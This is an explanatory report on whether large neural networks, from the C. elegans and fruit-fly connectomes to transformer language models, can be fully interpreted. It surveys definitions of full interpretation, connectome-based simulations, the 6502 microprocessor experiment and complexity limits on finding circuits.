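# Feasibility of Full-Scale Interpretation of Large Biological and Artificial Neural Networks

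## What would count as a full interpretation of a neural network?

A neural network is a collection of simple units joined by connections of differing strength. Brains are neural networks that evolved, while the artificial networks behind chatbots and image recognisers exist as numbers in a computer and acquire their abilities through training. Scientists understand the individual parts of both kinds fairly well but the whole poorly. A full interpretation would explain everything a network computes, in terms that a person can check and use to predict what the network will do. Nobody has such an explanation of any large network, and people who disagree about whether one is possible often mean different things by "full interpretation".

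Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained artificial network's internal parts produce its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it. It counts the "ambitious" pursuit of complete understanding as one of six orientations among researchers. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that an explanation in this field should concern the model itself, refer to things really present inside it, trace causes step by step, and be open to refutation.

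### Artificial and biological networks

A unit of an artificial network multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and all their activations together make up the network's internal state at that moment. The weights are learned in training rather than chosen by people. To train a language model, engineers start with random weights, have the model predict the next word of a text, and use a separate algorithm to adjust the weights so that the correct word becomes slightly more likely. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* says this process is repeated trillions of times and compares the researchers' role to that of a gardener watching a tomato plant grow. After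 training, the weights stay constant, while the activations change with every input.

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or long list of numbers, for each one. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own result. Within a layer, attention heads fetch information from earlier tokens, and blocks of ordinary units process it further. People who count a language model's neurons are counting these units. The model uses the final state of the stream to calculate a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next. It keeps some intermediate results to save computation, but most of the activations that produced a token are gone by the time a reader sees it.

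Researchers can read or overwrite any weight or activation while the network runs. They can also carry out an ablation, which means removing or overwriting a part to see what changes. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers can measure, replicate and manipulate a language model's internal operations and whole training history, but cannot do the same for a brain.

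A biological neuron is a cell that gathers electrical input from other cells and typically fires a spike, a pulse of about a millisecond, when its voltage crosses a threshold. The spike travels to the neuron's synapses, the contacts where it releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength and change as the animal learns, so a brain has no equivalent of fixed weights. Neuromodulators such as dopamine spread widely and alter how whole populations of neurons respond, so the same wiring can behave differently at different times. A connectome is a map of a nervous system's neurons and synapses. Recording the activity of those neurons is harder than mapping them. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), no method has yet recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons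 at once.

The table below compares sizes. The animal figures come from the same team's web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, which gives no total for mouse or human synapses. The rough mouse total is the summary's density of about 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre multiplied by a mouse brain's volume of 420 to 460 cubic millimetres. The human synapse count comes from a forum essay, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, and is not a primary measurement. The neuron count for GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's 2019 language model, comes from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, which also says that current frontier models have millions of neurons. Kimi K2 is a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with open weights, which anyone can download.

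| Network | Neurons | Connections | Origin of the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a roundworm | about 300 | about 6,200 synapses | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | about 50 million synapses | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Mouse | about 70 million | roughly 210 to 230 billion synapses | Zanichelli and colleagues; synapses by multiplication |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 170 trillion synapses | Zanichelli and colleagues; synapses from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* |
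| GPT-2 XL | 307,200 | about 1.5 billion weights | Hindustan Times; weights from OpenAI |
| Kimi K2 | millions | about 1 trillion weights | Weights from Moonshot AI; neurons as for frontier models generally |

GPT-2 XL has about twice as many neurons as a fly and thirty times as many connections. Kimi K2 has four or five times as many weights as a mouse has synapses, but a human has 170 times as many synapses as Kimi K2 has weights. Comparisons between weights and synapses are loose, because a weight is one number, while a synapse is a piece of living tissue with its own receptors and chemistry. They are tempting because, as the forum essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* suggests, knowing a brain's synapses and their strengths is like knowing an artificial network's weights.

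### Copying a network and understanding it

Copying an artificial network takes one command and reproduces its behaviour, but it doesn't explain how the network works. Copying a brain is still an unsolved problem. Zanichelli and colleagues, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs by any means, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the internal causes at a chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which would imitate the writer's style and opinions well enough. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none.

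Zanichelli and colleagues define a minimal emulation as one that covers nearly all the neurons, follows an accurate connectome, includes the different cell types and runs at the timescale of spikes. An emulation could meet this definition without anyone understanding it.

The usual account of what would still be missing comes from David Marr's *Vision* (1982), which distinguishes three levels at which one can describe an information-processing device: what it computes, which algorithm it uses, and what hardware it runs on. A cash register computes sums. It might add digit by digit and carry, or count up one penny at a time, and either method could run on cogs or on transistors. You can't tell from the totals which method it uses. A complete list of the transistors and their connections determines everything the machine will do, but it doesn't describe the method in a form that a person could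 use. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) similarly applies a framework from neuroscience to artificial networks.

A language model can be fully inspected at the hardware level. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* states that researchers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly but do not know why it produces the behaviour they see. They also know roughly what the model computes, which is a prediction of the next token. A full interpretation would describe the algorithm between these two levels. The natural parts of that algorithm may not be individual neurons, because under the superposition hypothesis a network stores more features (properties of the input or of the computation) than it has neurons.

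*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015), which predates large language models, asks what it would mean to understand a network if scientists already knew its full connectivity, the dynamics of every neuron, its learning rule and everything it encountered in training. Sometimes the answer is a short description of the network's activity. In one simulated network of 5,000 linear neurons, the pattern of connections confines the activity to six dimensions, so six numbers describe what all the neurons are doing at any moment. This example doesn't show whether a network that speaks English has such a summary.

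### Four standards

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, conceded in his 2025 essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the field has no watertight definition of "full understanding". At least four candidate definitions are in use, and their requirements differ considerably.

One test of a full interpretation is whether a person who had it could write the program by hand. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, proposed this test in a 2023 public debate with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a sceptic about the enterprise. He argued that someone who knew the algorithms inside a language model could write a decent one in Python without any training. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, had already imagined an intermediate language in which people could construct a strong image recogniser or Go player directly. The test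 is demanding because nobody knew how to program such abilities before training produced them, so the networks must contain methods that no programmer has thought of. Bushnaq allowed stored facts to count as data, like the contents of a hard disk, so the programmer would need to understand only how the network looks them up and uses them. He also required the description to be equivalent to what the network does at the low level, only simpler. Without this condition, a hand-written program could pass by doing the same job in some other way.

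A stricter standard requires that a person be able to answer any question about the network. A reply posted under *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that this is unattainable because AI systems absorb more detail about the world than anyone can hold in their head. With more time, a person could study only the details needed for each question, but to give a perfect answer they would still have to check the rest of the network for any structure that overturns it. The reply also doubts that we should settle for good heuristic arguments. It mentions self-repair, in which other parts of a model take over the work of a part that researchers have switched off, so an ablation can make an important part appear unimportant.

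The third standard, which researchers can already test, is that a simplified model should reproduce the network's performance. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, an essay on a funder's call for research proposals, recommends understanding a piece of a network well enough to replace it without making the network worse. Its best example is a group of neurons in an image model that appear to detect curves. When experimenters set these neurons to zero, accuracy fell by 3.3%, and replacing them with a hand-written curve detector recovered half of the loss. This result is encouraging but limited. The essay warns that the sample was small, and that zeroing a neuron may do so much damage that even a crude replacement would recover half of the loss.

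Gao proposes measurements of the same kind. In one, researchers explain when a feature is active, generate the activations that the explanation implies, and substitute them for the real ones. Another uses causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever an explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. If the network's performance drops, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. According to Gao, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures so far, so researchers use weaker ones.

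A replacement could pass such a test and still miss rare behaviour, because scores are averages over a sample of inputs, and behaviour that occurs once in a million cases hardly changes an average. A small network trained to imitate a large one might also score very well and explain nothing, so the replacement has to consist of steps that a person can follow.

The final standard is a proof that the network's behaviour stays within a stated bound for every input in some class. It is the most rigorous standard in that it does not rely on sampling, but it may not explain how the network works. For example, one can prove how accurate a small enough network is by running it on every possible input, without learning how it produces its outputs.

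Being able to answer any question about the network is the strictest of these demands, because anyone who could do that could also write the program, build the replacement and supply the proof. Reproducing the network's performance is the weakest. Giving an account that people can check and use for prediction falls between the two.

### Short recipes and long results

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording give a general reason for pessimism about meeting the stricter standards. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn what those lines do in an ordinary course. After training, however, the network's knowledge is stored in millions of weights. They observe that nobody can say how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to those weights.

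Their explanation is based on compressibility, or whether a short description can replace a long one. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Go has 10<sup>1600</sup> games even if we count only reasonably probable ones, assuming 800 moves with 100 options each, and nobody knows a compact way to judge a position. The rules of good play also have a heavy tail, meaning that the rules left off any short list would still improve the player considerably.

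Image recognition and language are like Go in this respect, because their complexity comes from the world. No general principle implies that clowns carry balloons, so a person has to learn it, along with facts about some 30,000 other categories of object. Lillicrap and Kording cite compression experiments consistent with this. Networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, did not readily shrink below about 100,000 free parameters, and the smaller versions were no easier for a human to understand.

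Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that the same holds for brains. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure, ignoring single atoms, because the atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past. Many neuroscientists hope for a similarly compact, middle-level description of the brain, but each neuron may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. Lillicrap and Kording therefore advise neuroscientists to study how the brain learns, arguing that biology's own contribution is limited because human DNA holds at most 6 billion bits. That is 750 megabytes, far more than 100 lines of code. Their case depends on most of this information being redundant or irrelevant to the brain, and they admit that nobody knows how much information the non-coding part of DNA conveys.

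If a full interpretation has to fit into a few pages or one person's head, incompressible weights make it impossible. But a long description can still be readable. An encyclopaedia is hard to compress, yet people can read it because it has an index and most of its entries stand on their own. Bushnaq's division between stored facts and the procedure that uses them assumes that trained networks have some comparable order, and only experiments can show whether they do. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* discusses one finding in favour, grokking, in which a model that has long only memorised its training examples abruptly begins to handle new ones correctly. The model's internal complexity, measured for instance by the length of its shortest description, typically falls as this happens. The clearest cases are small models trained on tidy problems such as modular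 arithmetic, which don't require remembering many unrelated facts.

The recipe also leaves out what people most want to know about a particular network, such as whether it will go wrong on some rare input. The same 100 lines of code produce different networks from different data, so nobody can tell from the code which of them will go wrong.

Lillicrap and Kording left the question open. They wrote that a trained image network may one day prove understandable, and that it must be far easier to understand than a human brain because researchers have all the information about it and can run any experiment. But they also allowed that real brains might be easier to understand if they are strongly modular, nearly linear or very noisy. They suggested that if understanding a network trained on a complex task is impossible, someone should start looking for a way to prove it.

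## Does a complete wiring diagram reveal how a brain computes?

Biologists have had most of the wiring diagram, or connectome, of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986. The worm has only 302 neurons, and researchers can recognise each one from one animal to the next. Yet nobody has derived the worm's behaviour from its connectome, which suggests that a wiring diagram is not enough to explain a nervous system. *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Boyden and colleagues, 2023), a proposal by 28 scientists, acknowledges that neuroscience cannot yet simulate any entire nervous system. It cites a remark by Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder that the diagram alone does not give the dynamics of even two neurons.

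The best-known attempt to simulate the worm is the OpenWorm project, which combined the physics of swimming and the properties of the worm's muscles with whatever data on its neurons others had published. Haspel and colleagues think it lacked experiments designed to supply the data for a faithful simulation. Its builders could not infer the neurons' settings from the worm's movements, because many different settings produce the same behaviour.

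### What the worm's map leaves out

A map made from electron-microscope images shows where two neurons touch, but often not whether the contact excites or inhibits, how strongly, or how fast. Knowing which genes a neuron uses helps only partly, since many neurons release both exciting and inhibiting chemicals. For instance, a worm neuron called AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, yet it excites AIY with a neuropeptide, a small signalling molecule made of amino acids. Neurons also send some signals without synapses, by releasing chemicals that drift through the fluid between cells until they reach a neuron with the right receptor.

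The map also omits the internal state of the cells, which can last for hours. An animal that feels sick several hours after tasting a new food will avoid that food later. Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015) found two molecular changes in the neurons of one brain region that seem to explain this. Both begin within half an hour of the taste, and one wears off after three hours and the other after eight. Someone who recorded such a neuron for a few minutes and assumed that only the last few seconds mattered would struggle to explain its behaviour.

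*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) measured how signals travel through the worm's head. The team bred worms whose neurons carry two added proteins. One lets a pulse of light switch on a chosen neuron (optogenetics), and the other glows more brightly when a neuron is active. They held 113 worms still under a microscope for up to 40 minutes each, switched on one neuron every 30 seconds, and recorded how the others responded. This gave them data on 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Under a strict statistical test, in 1,310 of these pairs one neuron reliably passed a signal to the other, directly or through intermediaries. A large fraction of the pairs connected by a direct synapse did not reliably pass a signal under this test.

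The team then simulated the same experiment from the connectome. They took the strength of each connection from the number of synapses and its sign from gene expression, and made standard assumptions about timing. Real responses tended to be stronger where the simulation predicted a strong response. But across all pairs, the simulation predicted the sizes of responses less accurately than guessing the average every time would have (R<sup>2</sup> was below zero).

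The mismatch might have come from wrong connection strengths and signs, so the team fitted both to the measurements, excluding only connections absent from the connectome. The fit improved but was still poor. Mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally matched the anatomy somewhat better than ordinary worms did, which suggests that part of the discrepancy comes from signals outside the synapses. For example, the neuron RID has few outgoing connections, all weak, yet activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that stayed silent in the simulation. These responses shrank or vanished in the mutants. The shortest wired routes from RID to these cells run through single-contact synapses that appear in only one of four worms' connectomes.

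Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs that seem to communicate only in this way, and they consider this a lower bound. The signals were about as fast as the others, sometimes arriving in less than a second, so a modeller can't leave them out as a slow background influence.

The size of the mismatch is uncertain. The added genes slowed the worms' crawling to 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, against 0.15 for normal worms, and some of the simulation's assumptions may be wrong. However, the silent synapses and the effects of RID are visible without simulation. It is less clear how far the result applies to large brains. Mammals also use neuropeptides, but these travel by diffusion, so distance may limit their speed and reach more than it does in a worm's tiny head.

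Raw synapse counts were a poor predictor of which of the worm's neurons are active together when nobody stimulates them. The simulation based on the connectome did better, and a simulation based on the atlas's measured responses did best. The atlas describes an average, though. A neuron's response to another could change in size, shape or even sign from one trial to the next, presumably because the worm's state had changed.

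### Measuring every neuron's response

Haspel and colleagues want to measure how each neuron turns the activity of its inputs into an output, which the wiring diagram omits. They propose to find this function for all 302 neurons and the muscle cells, then connect the functions to a simulated body. Passive recordings would not be enough, because a model can reproduce which neurons are active together and still be wrong about which ones drive the others. In a test on a simulated network of 100 neurons, longer recordings reduced the prediction error somewhat, but artificially disturbing the neurons during recording reduced it much more.

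They plan to breed worms in which each neuron has a 1-in-150 chance of being sensitive to light, so that one flash activates about two random neurons per worm. They estimate that they need roughly 900,000 seconds of recording, for instance ten seconds from each of 90,000 worms. (The paper gives this as 250 days, but it is 250 hours.) An automated microscope could process about 50,000 worms a year, so a single one would need less than two years. The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on how complicated a worm neuron is, which nobody knows yet.

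If the project worked, it would produce an emulation. Haspel and colleagues suggest, for example, training a separate transformer for every neuron, which would leave 302 transformers to interpret. They accept that prediction is only the first step. Researchers would then experiment on the emulation, removing individual neurons or connections to work out how it makes decisions or stores memories. The emulation would not have to reproduce learning, because learning takes longer than the few minutes for which researchers can conveniently record a worm.

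*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a simulation of a core group of neurons that control crawling, and compares its responses with those in the atlas. With no stimulus, the simulated neurons settle into a state that favours forward movement. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) groups the worm's neurons by how they synchronise in a simulation. These groups differ from the communities that other researchers found in the atlas, and the simulation still omits signalling outside the synapses.

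### The adult fly

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built a simulation from this map in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. It made surprisingly good predictions, even though evidence from the worm suggested that such a simulation would fail.

The model covers 127,400 neurons, each about as simple as a model neuron can be. A neuron adds up its inputs from other neurons, steadily loses charge, and fires and resets when its voltage reaches a threshold. The connections and the number of synapses in each came from the map. Whether a connection excites or inhibits came from an algorithm's prediction of which neurotransmitter each neuron releases, and the electrical constants came from earlier studies of flies. The only free parameter was how far a single synapse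 shifts the receiving neuron's voltage.

Shiu and colleagues tested the model mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, or feeding tube, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons in the model made MN9 fire. When the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the response depended on the actual wiring. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can each trigger the movement. In the model, all ten responded to sugar, and eight could activate MN9.

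The most informative test used 106 types of neuron from the feeding region. The team activated each type in the model and, using light, in live flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis lift, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types it predicted would have no effect, 4 had one. The model was therefore right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. This slightly overstates its skill, because only 14 types had any effect, and always predicting "no effect" would have scored 87%. Still, finding 10 of the 14 with only one false positive is impressive for a model with one free parameter.

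Some of the model's errors may come from what it leaves out. One cell type, Phantom, inhibits a neuron that seems to hold back the feeding circuit, so activating Phantom should release the circuit. But neurons in the model are silent until something excites them, so there is no inhibition for Phantom to remove. The model also wrongly predicted that another cell type, Usnea, has no role in feeding. When the team targeted Usnea alone and blocked a gene needed to process neuropeptides, the effect on feeding was the same as silencing the cells, so they probably depend on neuropeptide signals, which the model doesn't include.

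The fly model may have succeeded where the worm simulation failed partly because it was tested on an easier question. Shiu and colleagues asked whether one motor neuron would fire, whereas Randi and colleagues asked how large the response would be in every pair of neurons. Shiu and colleagues warn that their model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. Feeding is also a favourable case because the sensors and motor neurons both lie within the mapped tissue, and previous experiments had established what many of the cells do. The model also did well in a second test, on the circuit flies use to clean their antennae, but that circuit was already familiar too.

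Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues modelled a smaller part of the fly and fitted many more parameters in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024). Their model covered 64 cell types in the visual pathways that detect motion. The connectome fixed which cells connect and through how many synapses. The strength of a synapse and the electrical properties of each cell type were unknown, which left 734 free parameters. The team set these by training the network to detect motion in video, as one would train an AI model, rather than by fitting them to recordings from flies. The activity of the simulated cells then agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. For example, some cells responded when the light grew brighter and others when it grew dimmer, as in a real fly.

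The method needs a good guess about what the circuit is for. Biologists had known for decades that this part of the fly's visual system detects motion, but nobody could specify the task as precisely for most of a mammal's cortex. The 50 trained networks also arrived at different settings, and those that performed the task best tended to resemble the fly most.

A person reading the wiring can sometimes suggest what a circuit does. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) argues from connections alone that six cell types in the fly's visual system help it see shapes, because their inputs would make them respond to the orientation of an edge. This is closer to interpretation than the simulations are, because it gives a reason for the wiring that biologists could test by recording from the cells.

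Path lengths in the wiring diagram are a poor guide to how widely a signal will spread. Analyses of the fly connectome show short paths between almost any two neurons, which could mean that signals travel through the whole brain. But in the model of neural dynamics in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024), small groups of neurons work almost independently, and stimulating one group has little effect outside it. If real fly brains work this way, researchers could study them in pieces, which would greatly help with interpreting them fully. Only experiments that stimulate the neurons can show whether they do.

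### How many different brains fit one map

In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar simulated a "teacher" network to stand for a brain and a "student" network with the same connections and connection strengths. The student differed only in properties such as how sharply each neuron responds to its input. Similarly, a neuroscientist with a perfect connectome would know all the synapses but not how each cell behaves.

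The shared wiring often did not constrain the activity much, so students could learn to produce the same output as the teacher while their neurons did something quite different. When Beiran and Litwin-Kumar also trained the students to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the activity of the unrecorded neurons came to match the teacher's too. The number of recordings needed depended on how many dimensions the network's activity had, not on the total number of neurons. The same theory could help researchers choose which neurons to record first.

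This is encouraging for large brains because it suggests that nobody will have to record every neuron. But the result comes from a setting in which the student has the correct connection strengths and obeys the same equations as the teacher. A connectome gives synapse counts rather than strengths, and it does not include neuropeptides. The result is also slightly at odds with work on the fly's visual system, where training on a task was enough without any recordings. Lappalainen and colleagues suggest that sparse wiring makes such success more likely, because the map rules out far more possibilities when each neuron connects to only a few others.

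### Mapping mammals

Maps of mammalian brains at this level of detail cover only small pieces. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of about one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, roughly 0.2% of the animal's brain, with some 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. Before cutting up the tissue, the consortium recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in it while the mouse watched videos, so researchers can compare wiring with activity in the same animal. Zanichelli and colleagues describe datasets of this kind as exceptionally rare.

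The cost of mapping has fallen steeply. The same team estimates that each neuron cost $16,500 in the original worm connectome and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, the 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost $7 billion. Mouse neurons are also larger and more intricate than those of a larval fish, so people must spend longer correcting the software's errors. The images of even a small mammalian brain could fill exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes). Newer methods expand the tissue so that light microscopes can resolve the synapses. They can also label particular molecules, which could supply some of the chemistry that electron microscopes miss.

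Recording neural activity is further behind. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million cortical neurons at once, and they track calcium, which changes too slowly to show every spike. Zanichelli and colleagues expect connectomes of ever larger brains to become feasible while single-cell recordings still cover only a small part of them. Researchers would then have to infer how most neurons behave from their structure and chemistry. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's small subset of recorded neurons might not be small for a mouse. That depends on how many dimensions the mouse's brain activity has, which may differ between a featureless box and a field.

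### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a system with no missing data. They chose the MOS 6502, a chip whose design engineers know completely, which ran the Apple I and, in a variant, an early Atari game console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and the wires between them, which made a detailed simulation possible. Jonas and Kording therefore had a complete connectome, a recording of every transistor at every moment, and the ability to alter any part. They used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

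Neuroscientists often damage or silence a part of the brain and see which ability disappears. Jonas and Kording began with the same kind of test, disabling each transistor in turn and checking whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting, and disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. No part of the chip is dedicated to a particular game. Its transistors carry out simple operations such as adding two binary digits, and one game may need an operation that another can do without. A researcher who saw the same pattern in neurons might wrongly report having found the cells for Donkey Kong.

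Next they looked at tuning, meaning how a cell's activity varies with some property of the world. Neuroscientists have found cells in the visual cortex that respond most to edges at a particular angle. Jonas and Kording compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel and found that some transistors were clearly tuned to a particular brightness. The statistical relationship was real but misleading about function, because those transistors affect the brightness of the screen only very indirectly.

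Averaging activity over a region of the chip revealed rhythms like those that electrodes pick up in a brain. Another method, which compresses the activity of all transistors into a few patterns, found traces of the chip's clock and of the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But none of the analyses came close to an engineer's explanation, in which the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, moves numbers between a few small stores called registers, sends them through an arithmetic unit, and begins again.

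One reply is that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain. The games are programs stored in a separate memory, and the chip would run any other program just as well, so there is little reason to expect a transistor to be specific to one game. A fly's feeding circuit, by contrast, evolved for feeding. Shiu and colleagues also switched neurons on and off one at a time, and they found many of the right cells. Jonas and Kording acknowledged that chips and brains differ in many ways, but doubted that methods that fail on a chip would work on a brain, which is more complex.

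One could also object that no good scientist would study a chip like this. Three games are very few inputs, and they test no hypothesis about how the chip works. An experimenter who suspected that the chip did arithmetic could feed it pairs of numbers and check which transistors' activity varied with the sums. This experiment would soon find the adder, but only someone who already had the idea of an adder would think of running it. The brain's equivalent of an adder may be something nobody has a concept for yet.

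Kording also co-authored the worm proposal, which presents data as the long-standing limiting factor. The two positions are compatible if the worm project aims to build a working copy. Enough data will produce a copy, but understanding the algorithm also requires ideas about what the parts might be doing.

### Are brains or AI models easier to read?

People who study an AI model are in nearly the same position as Jonas and Kording with their chip. They can change one number in the network, rerun it on the same input, and undo any damage. A neuroscientist works with a living animal that never returns to exactly the same state, and has to destroy its brain to map it. One might therefore expect researchers to understand AI models much better than brains.

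In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner discovered places in a rat's brain where an electric current acts as a reward, and Robert Heath reported similar results in humans in 1963. This is equivalent to scientists with 1960s technology finding the reward signal in alien AI systems that are each unique, always running and impossible to copy. The scientists could insert at most ten electrodes into each system, all far bigger than the circuits around them, and few people would expect them to succeed.

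If brains are easier to interpret than artificial networks, sparse wiring may be one reason. In a typical artificial network, a neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, so it can pick out a concept even if the network spreads that concept over hundreds of neurons. A brain cell receives input from a far smaller share of other cells, which may favour representing each concept in a few cells. Brain activity also uses energy, which discourages spreading a computation widely. Brains also have stable modules. The substantia nigra, a small region involved in movement and reward, sits in the same place and does much the same job in different people and even in different species. An artificial network retrained from a new random start may put the same function somewhere else.

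These guesses are reasonable, but there is little evidence for them. Many more people have studied brains, and for much longer, and journals prefer positive results. Finding a spot where a current feels rewarding also falls far short of explaining the algorithm that uses the reward. The worm's sparse wiring and fixed neuron positions have helped researchers identify its cells far more than explain what the cells compute together.

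The 2023 essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* defends the opposite ranking. It argues that any general intelligence probably has to consist of a great many simple connected units, and that the matrices of current AI models are the easiest such systems to study. Their units compute in sync, whereas spiking neurons fire asynchronously. Their weights are also stored as digital numbers, whereas reading the strength of a synapse in tissue can be a major undertaking. Like Lillicrap and Kording's argument, the essay attributes the difficulty of understanding these models to the world they have learned about, so it expects any other system that predicted human text as well as GPT-4 to be about as hard to understand.

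Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argues in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* that people can understand what a circuit is useful for without understanding how it works. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the range of human abilities.) His main example is a circuit of about thirty neurons in the stomach of crabs and lobsters. Biologists have its wiring diagram and have studied it for decades, but they still cannot fully explain how it works. Its function is to produce a rhythm, which a programmer can do in one line of code. He also mentions an electronic circuit of 37 logic gates that Adrian Thompson evolved by computer in 1996, which relied on stray electrical effects and behaved differently on supposedly identical chips.

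Byrnes expects the learning algorithm of the neocortex, the large outer part of a mammal's brain, to have an explanation people can understand too, because it does one general job, learning to predict and to choose actions. He is less hopeful about the older parts that house instincts. An instinct might help in 500 situations and do harm in 499, in which case its exact form has no simple reason. He claims that the principles of human intelligence will be easier to find than those of a tiny worm's nervous system. One commenter objected that this compares abstract algorithms in the human with molecular details in the worm. Byrnes agreed that a human brain is far harder to understand on a like-for-like comparison, but said he had meant to compare one known set of human abilities with every quirk that helps a worm survive. He presents this as intuition, and he had not checked the research on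 the stomach circuit himself.

Understanding a learning algorithm would not be enough to tell us what it had learned. Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, asks where an AI system would store facts such as "tires are usually black." If programmers wrote all such facts and their many exceptions into the source code, the code would be too long for anyone to understand. If the system learns them instead, the learning algorithm may be short and clear, but the resulting model may still be hard to understand, as GPT-3 is despite its own short and clear learning algorithm.

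Some readers objected that a well-designed learning algorithm could store its knowledge in a known format, so that even if a system held a billion concepts, people could look up any one of them and see what it does. Others would accept an unreadable store of facts as long as they could read the system's goals, since a very capable system will know things that people don't understand anyway. Reading the goals would be useful for safety, but it would fall well short of a full interpretation. Nobody chose a known format for brains or for current AI models, so researchers have to discover how these networks store what they know.

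## Does theory rule out recovering the algorithm of a large network?

Researchers can read every weight in a trained AI model and rerun it on any input, but several theoretical arguments suggest that this access may not be enough to recover the model's algorithm. The search could take impractically long, or more than one algorithm could fit the network. The correct description could be nearly as long as the network, and an unexamined part of the network could contradict a proposed description. These arguments rule out some strong promises about interpretation, but none of them shows that people can't understand the networks they actually train.

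### The cost of searching for a circuit

Many researchers expect artificial networks to be easy to reverse-engineer because they can see and change everything inside. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) calls this belief folklore and examines it mathematically. It considers the multi-layer perceptron, a network made only of layers of units, each layer feeding the next. Transformers contain blocks of this kind.

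They define a circuit as any subset of the neurons together with the connections among them. A researcher might well start with their basic question: given a network, an input x and a number u, is there a circuit of at most u neurons that produces the same output on x as the whole network? They call such a circuit sufficient. A more demanding version requires the circuit to match the network on every possible input.

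You could try every subset, but a network of n neurons has 2<sup>n</sup> of them. For 300 neurons, about as many as a roundworm has, that is 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. So it matters whether there is a faster method. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n<sup>2</sup>. With n<sup>2</sup>, doubling the size quadruples the time, whereas with 2<sup>n</sup> every additional neuron doubles it.

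Adolfi and colleagues proved that both versions of the question are NP-hard. NP is a large class of yes-or-no problems in which anyone can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". An NP-hard problem is at least as difficult as every problem in NP, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method in half a century, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

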